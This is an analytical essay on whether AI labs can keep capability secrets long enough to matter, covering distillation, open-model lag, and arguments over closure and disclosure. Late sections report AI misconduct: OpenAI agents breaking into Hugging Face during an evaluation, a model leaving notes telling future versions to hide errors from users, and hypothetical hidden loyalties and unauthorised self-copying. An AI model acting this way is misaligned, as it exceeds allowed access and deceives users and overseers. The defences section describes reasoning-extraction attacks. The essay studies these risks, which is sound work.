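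Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, account details and the timing of requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. But it competes with these firms, and it used the February announcement to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the rivals' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", although the company could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Some researchers look for words that one model uses unusually often in other models' writing, to work out which of them were trained on its outputs. This method suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI is unsure how much to trust that finding.

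DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment in February (iTnews, *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says*). Most of the replies have come from the Chinese government. Its embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing took intellectual property seriously (quoted in TechRadar). At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the Americans that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, but made no promises (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

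Distillation itself is not illegal, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early research on reasoning relied on Gemini. The American complaint is about fraud, breach of contract and scale.

The American government has mostly issued warnings. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July officials claimed that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions (The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. They called distillation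 "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop their models (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound".

By mid-October the United States had not put any of these companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres, which limits the computing power they can train with, whatever data they use.

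### Defences

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, and the leading American labs now generally do the same with their models, showing a summary or nothing. A model's reasoning often contains steps that the final answer leaves out, which makes it especially good training material. Rivals therefore try to trick the models into revealing it in full. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones.

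Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%, but calls the evidence early. Both companies were evaluating their own work. They can also count only the attempts they detect, so if a rival had found a method that was harder to detect, the figures would overstate their success.

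Hiding a model's reasoning from rivals is bad for safety, because outside researchers can't check it for signs of deception either. Rivals can also still see the model's answers, because a lab has to deliver working code to any programmer who pays for it, including a rival posing as one.

Labs therefore try to identify who is using their models. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on the account types that fraudsters used most, such as student and start-up accounts, and looks for many accounts sending similar requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. But resellers replace banned accounts quickly, and one reseller network was running more than 20,000 at once. Some resellers also sell saved conversations, so a rival may not have to query the lab's model at all.

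Google and OpenAI disagree about whom to serve. Google sells access in Singapore and Hong Kong and relies on terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it thinks it can enforce its rules (both policies are described in the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*). In June OpenAI suspended API users connected with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation.

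Anthropic has gone further, announcing that it would make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, for people who used it to develop competing models (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected this to affect about 0.03% of its traffic. Honest customers can't be sure whether they are affected.

The defences against distillation may be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and that a single unnamed source familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. The new limits on computing power may delay the model further. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three or four times its size thanks to a new design. If that is true, losing access to American models did not stop Z.ai from improving.

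The surest defence against distillation is to keep a model from the public. All seven labs had tried to distil models that anyone could buy, but Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected customers.

### Selling access as partial closure

Yudkowsky's three levels of closure, written in 2017, cover what researchers publish and what they tell colleagues, but don't mention selling the model's answers. His adequate level of security would in effect rule out such sales because it cuts the AGI off from outside networks, though he meant that to stop thieves. He was picturing a project that builds its system in private, but the labs that came closest to AGI were companies with millions of customers.

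A company that sells access to its model keeps the weights, the code and most of its insights secret, but every answer lets rivals copy a little of the model's ability. The company can limit this by hiding the model's reasoning, screening customer accounts and holding back its best model. Each of these measures makes the product less useful or shrinks its market, which reduces the revenue the company uses to buy the computing power that keeps it ahead.

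A careful team could close both routes during its dangerous year by not releasing or demonstrating anything, which would leave rivals with no answers to collect and no proof that the goal was within reach. But the team would have to fund that year without selling its most valuable product, and it would still be exposed to anyone who had learned enough from its earlier products.

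## How much the secrets are worth and how long they last

Closing off every route by which insights leave a lab is only worthwhile if those insights put the lab months ahead of its nearest rival. The length of that lead depends on how much computing power a secret saves and how long rivals take to discover it or stop needing it. Outsiders' rough estimates of both mostly suggest a lead of months, while Yudkowsky's argument requires at least a year.

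### Separating knowledge from computing power

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from its developer's own methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had the training computation and the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test in many subjects. They then fitted a single equation:

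ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

- y is the model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer.
- C is the training computation, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.
- δ depends on the period in which the model came out. It captures improvements that the whole field shared.
- ν depends on the company. This is the "secret sauce".
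- ε is whatever remains, and belongs to the individual model.

They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the computation multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Microsoft's ν was 1.41 higher than that of small developers. A small developer would therefore have needed 10^(1.41/0.79), or about 60, times Microsoft's computation to get the same score.

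Across all 809 models, computation explained 32% of the variation in scores and the company explained 14%. The study's main range for company effects was 14% to 18%, though they reached 34% in some narrower samples. Nearly half of the variation, 47%, was specific to individual models. Even among models from the same company and period, one at the 90th percentile used its computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of those models were specialised for other tasks, but a company evidently doesn't benefit equally from a secret in every model it makes.

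Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the best models' performance to computation: 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top model in their first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model in their last. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. More computation added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between Meta's and OpenAI's company effects added only 0.3, equivalent to slightly more than doubling the computation. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which subtracted 1.3.

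Secrets mattered more for small models. The compute a major developer needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and companies' own methods contributed about as much to this as shared progress did.

### What the company figures include

The companies with the highest efficiency were not the ones with the strongest models. The study publishes its coefficients, which give the following factors.

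| Developer | Computation a small developer would need to match it | Clearly different from a small developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times as much | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60 times | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 times | Yes |
| xAI | 13 times | No |
| OpenAI | 10 times | No |
| Anthropic | 9 times | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 times | Yes |
| Google | 6 times | Yes |
| Meta | 5 times | Barely |
| DeepSeek | 2 times | No |

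The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show that these companies have any secret sauce. The published standard error for OpenAI is consistent with anything between a fifth of and about 550 times a small developer's efficiency. The data include few models from these companies, and the computation figures for those models are mostly guesses.

The factors near 60 probably come more from computation spent on training larger models than from secrets. Mertens and colleagues count access to a "teacher" model as part of a company's technology. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model at the end of the 50-fold decline, by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version on the larger one's outputs. The study's figure of 10^21.4 operations seems to cover only the retraining. Microsoft likewise trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models.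 A rival that learned these methods would still need a larger model to use them.

For open models, the researchers took parameter counts from a Hugging Face leaderboard and training token counts from the developers' web pages and papers. For the leading closed models, they relied on estimates published by the website LifeArchitect.ai. Any error in those estimates directly affects the result. If OpenAI used a tenth of the computation the site lists, it is ten times as efficient as the researchers calculated. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 operations, looks high. It is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released several months later.

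The study's starting point for the frontier, Llama 2, is also too low. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 26 times as much computation as training Llama 2. Starting from Llama 2 makes the computation used to train the best models appear to grow almost 5,000-fold in 19 months. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, it would have grown about 13-fold.

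A fixed company effect also misses temporary secrets. If a lab discovers a method and uses it in only one model before other labs learn it, most of the gain ends up in ε. The researchers excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much computation those models use while answering. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, before reasoning became standard, and the main results rest on one test. On a second test, of competition mathematics, company methods mattered somewhat more.

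Computation probably matters more than secrets at the frontier, since only very large errors in the estimates would reverse that finding. The exact percentages are much less reliable. For closure, it is more useful to compare leading labs with each other, because a careful team has to stay ahead of them and has little to fear from small developers. By the factors in the table, xAI gets about twice as much from its computation as Google does. By the study's separate estimate for large models, the difference is almost sevenfold. Either figure could be wrong by a wide margin.

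### How far open models are behind

The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. It's easier to measure than a secret because it requires only test scores and release dates. Epoch AI calculated the lag in 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
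2. It recalculated all the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, to see how uncertain they were.
3. It found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than this open model. An open model passed if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.
4. The time since that date was the lag for the day, and Epoch AI averaged it over the whole period.

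The average lag was four months. The 5% rule favours open models, and if they have to score higher outright, the lag rises to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by a plain comparison Kimi was at least five months behind at release.

The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

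An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, found an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023 (rounded down to three in the headline) and a gap of 7 points. Its 90% interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months and its method was slightly different, so the rise to four months is not good evidence that open models have fallen further behind. The lag also varied widely. DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in mid-2024 Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model.

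Both analyses probably underestimate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers put more effort into raising their public scores. A comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones.

The other reason is that a lab's best model may not be on sale. The index can only include models that outsiders have tested, so it measures the lag from when a closed lab releases a model, not from when it finishes training it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. DeepSeek matched the model 14 months after its release, which was about 21 months after OpenAI had finished training it. The delay between training and release now seems shorter. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February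 2026, 114 days before it released Fable. Open developers also take time to release their models, so measuring from the end of training for both lengthens the lag only by the difference between their delays.

### Hacking and other specific skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking, where a few months matter a great deal to people who defend computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with older closed models in two ways.

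On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. Taking it over required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI combined the two results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months. It considers the network attack weaker evidence because it used only a few such networks. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

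A lag of a few months can still leave a large difference in ability. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen came in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its July figure couldn't predict how soon open models would match those two models.

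In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking ability. The lag may have grown again after April's jumps, though this compares results from different organisations' tests.

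Cloutier and colleagues think that a frontier lab usually moves ahead by finding a new way to make models more useful, and that the others catch up once they work out what it did. They divide the history of language models into three periods and measure how long open developers took to match the first closed model of each. Catching up took about 17 months in the early period, going by the release dates of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1, and 8.5 months in the reasoning period. In the current period of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

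The researchers infer that the time taken to match a period's first model halves with each period, but three periods are too few to establish that, and they chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste. A model that matches the first model of a period can also still be behind the frontier. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Other estimates fall in a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index, which also combines benchmarks. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score on it after 3.4 months, but by then Claude Fable 5 was already 9 points higher. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated a gap of four to eight months from other organisations' data.

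| Estimate | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | 3.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Programming and other agent work | 4.8–6 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
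| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 2–6 |

### What insiders know

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), a post from the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate how much an outsider would learn by taking a job at a frontier lab. Buck guesses that the private information would help him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the lab employees he asked gave a similar answer on average.

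He thinks the labs have few important algorithmic secrets, for several reasons. Open models aren't far behind, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. Outsiders can also learn much of how training works from these models. Competition now forces companies to release a model soon after they finish testing it, and some companies are good at following rumours about the others. He knows of little that several labs knew and the public didn't.

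The post also lists exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the Chinchilla result, which describes how to balance a model's size against its training data, before DeepMind published it. OpenAI also learned early that scaling up reinforcement learning on long tasks would not by itself produce huge gains. This negative result could have saved a rival a lot of money.

The most important exception was the method behind o1. OpenAI had an early version, known as Q*, by November 2023, but didn't release o1-preview until September 2024. DeepSeek published R1 four months later, so there was no full public recipe for about 14 months. That is longer than the year Yudkowsky's argument requires, although other closed labs may have found the method sooner. Buck had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other labs already knew the method.

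The figure of 2.5 months measures how much the information would help someone trying to make AI safe, not how much it would help a competitor. Buck says that none of the publicly known architecture changes since GPT-1 matter for understanding alignment. Yet some of them saved developers a great deal of money. The details of a training run could likewise be useless to him and still save a rival lab months.

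Some readers disputed his first reason. One replied that open developers concentrate on programming and agent tasks, so they are further behind in other areas, and that their training data may contain more test questions. But this reader agreed that the labs have few important secrets, and attributed their lead mostly to computing power. Another said that a researcher learns less from reading a lab's internal documents than from being able to run experiments there. If so, the knowledge in a leaked document is worth less to a rival than to the lab that produced it.

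Buck and Anders note that open developers probably relied heavily on distillation, which can raise a model's scores even when its developer's own methods are well behind. The gap in capability therefore understates how far behind these developers are in knowledge.

### Converting a saving into months

A simple formula connects the size of a secret with its duration. Suppose a leader knows a method that makes its computation worth m times as much, and then stops to work on safety. Its rival has the same hardware but not the method. The rival's effective compute, meaning its computation multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows by a factor g each year. After t years it has grown by g^t, and the rival catches up when this equals m. The secret therefore buys

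t = ln(m) / ln(g) years

If only training compute grows, at the rate of about fivefold a year that Epoch AI estimates, g is 5. Rivals also benefit from methods that the whole field learns. Mertens and colleagues estimate that this shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold between their first and last periods. That is about 3.5-fold a year between the periods' midpoints, though almost all of the gain came in the first half. Using a round figure of threefold a year for shared progress, g becomes 5 × 3, or 15.

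| Saving in computation (m) | Lead if g = 5 | Lead if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 15 times | 20 months | 12 months |
| 25 times | 24 months | 14 months |
| 225 times | 40 months | 24 months |

A lab can gain a large lead from several modest secrets, because efficiency gains multiply. Four separate methods that each make training 1.5 times as efficient together make it about 5 times as efficient. Rivals may discover these methods at different times, in which case the lead shrinks in steps.

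The formula makes several assumptions.

- The rival doesn't discover the secret. If it does so after four months, the lead ends soon afterwards, once it has trained a model with the new method.
- Both start with the same computing power. A rival with a tenth as much needs another 17 months to catch up if g is 5, or 10 months if g is 15.
- Growth continues at the same rate. Mertens and colleagues doubt that computation can keep growing as it has. If g fell to 2, a threefold saving would buy 19 months, so secrets would last much longer in a world that was running out of chips or electricity.
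- The secret works like extra computation. Some don't. A rival without the method behind o1 could not simply have trained a larger model of the old kind and expected the same skill in mathematics.

The open-closed lag provides a rough check on the assumption of equal computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. By the formula, that difference should put an open developer 10 to 17 months behind, before counting any secrets. Most estimates of the actual lag are between three and seven months. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. It used about an eleventh of the computation that Epoch AI tentatively estimates for GPT-5.

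Open developers are therefore catching up faster than their computing power would suggest. Distillation, published methods and benchmarks that overstate open models' abilities could all contribute. If the closed labs have valuable secrets, these factors are cancelling out most of the benefit of those secrets.

### The lead that closure needs

By the formula, the one-year lead in Yudkowsky's argument requires secrets worth a factor of 5 if only computation grows, or 15 if rivals' methods improve too. The two-year lead he set as the adequate level of resources requires a factor of 25 or 225, respectively.

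The roughly twofold difference that Mertens and colleagues found between xAI and Google would give the leader three to six months. The sevenfold figure for large models would give 8 to 14 months, so only the most favourable combination exceeds a year. None of these comparisons gives a lead close to two years unless the leader also has far more computing power than everyone else.

Released models suggest that the leading labs are even closer together than this. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and Google followed with Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later. The three models score within 1.4 points of one another on Epoch AI's index, less than the uncertainty in any one score. Meta's Muse Spark reached the same level in April. None of these companies could have paused for a year and stayed ahead, however well it kept its secrets. An unreleased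 model could give one of them a longer lead than outsiders can see, but a one-year lead would be several times longer than the delay before Fable.

OpenAI probably had a lead of about a year with GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, the first Anthropic model to match it on the index, came out almost 12 months after GPT-4's release and 19 months after OpenAI had finished training it. Google may have been somewhat closer. Few companies at the time had the hardware or experience to train such a model, so secrecy explains only part of the lead.

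If computation explains most of a frontier model's performance, closure protects only the smaller part of a leader's advantage. A secret that gives a threefold gain still helps, because the five to eight months it provides are a large part of the year the careful team needs. But the team would also need much more computing power or a way to do its safety work faster.

### If AI systems did most of the research

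The figures so far come from a period when people did most of the research. Automating that research could make secrets much more or much less valuable, depending on who has the automation.

Suppose every leading lab automates its research, and shared progress in methods rises from threefold to thirtyfold a year. If computation still grows fivefold a year, g, the product of the two, becomes 150. A secret worth a factor of three then gives a lead of about two and a half months, and a one-year lead requires a secret worth a factor of 150. Six months of secrecy would hide far more progress than it does today, but rivals would also make that progress themselves faster.

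If only the leader automates its research, its methods improve thirtyfold a year while its rivals' improve threefold. Its advantage grows tenfold each year, and after about 14 months it reaches the factor of 15 that a one-year lead requires. Closure would then matter more than it does now, because the leader would produce secrets faster than its rivals could rediscover them. These growth rates are illustrative. Experiments need computing power too, so a lab with a thousand automated researchers and too few chips might progress much more slowly.

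Buck and Anders expect such a leader to become more secretive. A company confident of its lead has less reason to release its best model and can keep it for its own research. Outsiders would then take longer to find out what its systems could do. The leader would also depend on fewer people, so rivals would find it harder to learn its secrets by hiring its staff. But if it sold the model, rivals could use it to automate their own research.

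## Whether closure is the right standard

Most secrets at the frontier seem to last for months, less than the year that Yudkowsky's 2017 argument requires. Supporters of closure still have a good reason to favor withholding a method while nobody knows whether it is dangerous, because a lab can publish it later but can't make it secret again after publishing.

Critics answer that delay can also do permanent harm. If outside researchers would have found a flaw in the method, the lab can't recover the months it spent unaware of it. Supporters reply that publishing too early is worse, because the lab may give up the only time it would ever have had for safety work, while a lab that publishes too late has gone without some help. This argument is convincing only if closure protects a lead and outsiders would not have helped much.

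### How openness changes the race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected openness to shrink the leader's lead in the AI race. He used "openness" to mean promptly releasing all relevant code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

1. Developers differ in their algorithms, code, computing power and data. If everyone publishes, only computing power and data still separate them.
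2. More developers can then work close to the frontier.
3. A leader can't pause without losing its place. Suppose it needs six months to design and test a way of controlling its system after everything else works. In a close race, a less careful rival overtakes it in that time.
4. For the same reason, the leader can't accept a safety measure that makes its system, say, a hundred times slower.
5. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

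Adding competitors can greatly increase the risk that at least one goes ahead recklessly. If each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, that risk is 27% with three competitors and 65% with ten.

Bostrom also thought that openness could make AI safer. He argued that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because tests of capability give them more objective feedback. Outsiders who correct this bias therefore help safety more than capability, and they have less commercial interest in speed. He made an exception for a group unusually devoted to safety, which might lose its focus by letting less conscientious people in. Yudkowsky's ideal project would qualify, but it is much less clear that any existing company does.

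Openness could also make the race between labs less intense, because developers who expect to share in the benefits whoever wins have less reason to cut corners. But this works only if labs commit to sharing, since a lab that can close later won't reassure its rivals. Bostrom saw that such a commitment conflicts with another attractive plan, which is to publish early and stop near the end of the race. Early publication does little harm under that plan because the ideas would have spread anyway by the time they became dangerous. OpenAI's history looks roughly like that plan, whatever its reasons were.

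On balance, Bostrom's reasoning favours keeping methods closed in the final stage of AI development. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. But he wrote when AI companies still published most of their work. They now withhold much more, but the leading labs still release comparable models within weeks of one another. No lab therefore has an option to pause, so closure can't preserve one.

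### What a secret project can miss

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once accepted the argument that secrecy slows racing but later changed his mind. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he wrote that rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not a lab announces its progress, so keeping AGI secret would slow them very little. He added that secrecy would exclude most of the people who might notice a mistake.

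Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically learns about a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay while they use the system to build stronger ones, because they will fear a public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the system is aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which concerns to take seriously. Involving the White House would not help much, since it would hesitate to consult outside experts who might leak.

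His main worry is a system that tries to stop its developers from noticing and fixing a fault. Once such a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access, one fault of this kind could be catastrophic. More reviewers would help for the same reason that more competitors hurt, which is that small independent chances add up. If each reviewer independently has a 2% chance of spotting a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one spots it is 45% with 30 reviewers and more than 99% with 300. Colleagues in a silo are less independent because they share assumptions and a deadline.

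Some dangerous behaviour appears long before a model is on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. The model might, for instance, run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo, which tests models for deception, points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind July's attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into during an evaluation. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also found GPT-5.6 Sol leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. Insiders caught that problem, but outsiders know about it only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

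A defender of closure could reply that having many reviewers is a poor substitute for having skilled ones. Yudkowsky's list requires someone with real authority who can foresee how alignment might fail, and a thousand outsiders without that ability may miss the same flaw. A project could also hire more reviewers and swear them to secrecy. That would address the shortage of people, but the project's leaders could still overrule them all without anyone else finding out.

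The other reply is that disclosure helps rivals. Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate this problem, because China's government will learn most of the information by spying anyway. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. But Soviet spying is weak evidence of how quickly an American competitor or an open-weight developer would find out. Earlier cases also count against his view. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities seems to have sped up other developers more than anything else did, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI showed that o1 worked. Announcing a new ability can give away much more than publishing a safety argument, which probably gives away little.

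### Secrecy and power

Even an aligned AGI could be dangerous if very few people control it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought explain that a coup today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to cooperate. AI systems that can do their jobs could remove this obstacle, because they would obey whoever controls them. Developers could also train a hidden loyalty into a model, and that model might pass it on to the models it helps build.

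Silos make an AI-enabled coup easier. If only five people may see how a lab trains its strongest model, they could add a hidden loyalty with little risk that a colleague would notice. A lab that keeps its best system internal also has exclusive use of whatever abilities it has in hacking, planning or persuasion. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends audits for hidden loyalties, rules on how a company's leaders may use its AI, access for several independent institutions, and strong security, since an intruder could tamper with a model too. But it doesn't recommend publishing the training method.

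Yudkowsky partly anticipated the problem by requiring trustworthy command and a credible commitment to the common good. Kokotajlo replies that even well-meaning people would face temptation. For example, leaders who fear prosecution for reckless decisions might ask their AI how to avoid a trial. Yudkowsky also wanted a board that would accept that its technical leaders had the power to erase the disks. He saw this as a way to prevent a reckless release, but someone worried about coups would see a few engineers whom nobody can overrule.

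Advocates of open-source AI go further and want the models themselves to be public. Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a statement quoted by CSET, a Georgetown University policy research centre, that the near-term dangers of proprietary systems controlling "everyone's digital diet" are considerably greater than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open systems. He also expected open models to benefit safety, economic growth and cultural diversity. Zuckerberg argued that openness would stop power from concentrating in a few companies.

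Openness does not always protect against concentration of power. Bostrom observed that if everyone has the same algorithms, power depends more on computing hardware, and therefore on existing wealth. He also saw that openness might help a very small group, because under complete closure each group has to make every discovery itself, which strongly favours large groups. Suppose AGI needs three discoveries, all unlikely, and a group's chance of making each is proportional to its size. A group twice as large is then eight times as likely to make all three. If the first two are public, it is only twice as likely to make the last one. A world with many independent AGI developers is also dangerous, because one of them may eventually build a weapon nobody can defend against.

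So the argument from power is strong against secrecy about what an AI system can do and who is using it, but much weaker against secrecy about how to build one.

### Keeping methods secret and disclosing the rest

People who accept both the argument about racing and the objections to secrecy tend to favour selective disclosure, in which a lab withholds its methods and weights but tells outsiders what its systems can do, why it believes they are safe and what has gone wrong. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Bostrom recommended partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans.

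Kokotajlo's version is the most detailed. Once its systems reach a certain level, a company would publish its best internal scores on every important capability test. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also keep a public safety case, a structured argument that the system doesn't endanger people, and let employees criticise it publicly without permission. He would accept some loss of secrecy because he estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to examining the models and safety cases.

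Companies rarely disclose this much voluntarily, and their average score on the Transparency Index fell in 2025. Three sets of rules now require some of this disclosure.

| Rules | Who sees what | Protection for trade secrets | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public sees safety policies and a report on each new frontier model. State officials receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. | Companies can redact trade secrets but must describe and justify the redaction. Reports to officials are exempt from public-records requests. | Yes, in January 2026 |
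| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office receives safety reports and, on request, technical documentation. Customers building on a model receive less, and the public may see summaries. | Officials must keep the information confidential, and companies can remove sensitive details from summaries. | Yes, the underlying duties began in August 2025 and the EU's power to fine in August 2026 |
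| New York's RAISE Act | The public sees safety policies. A state office receives incident reports. | Companies can redact trade secrets. | No, it takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 comes closest to Kokotajlo's proposal because it covers unreleased models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. SB 53 also protects employees who work on such risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities. But the company writes the summary itself, and the law gives the officials who read it no general right to inspect the model.

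The EU code asks companies to document a model's architecture, size, training process and use of computing power for the AI Office, which comes much closer to a capability insight than anything California requires. Officials could leak this information, so EU rules trade some closure for supervision. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to, but the AI Act's underlying duties also bind companies that haven't signed. Those duties mostly apply when a company sells or otherwise supplies its model in Europe, so a project that kept its AGI internal for a year could largely avoid them at the time when Kokotajlo thinks outsiders would most need information.

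Incidents are usually the easiest thing to disclose, because a company can explain what its agents did without explaining how it trained them. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a court accepts that figure, voluntary announcements will look like a poor substitute for mandatory reports.

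### Outsiders inside the labs

Written reports contain what a company thought to include, but an embedded evaluator works inside the company and can look for things it missed. Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access" too.

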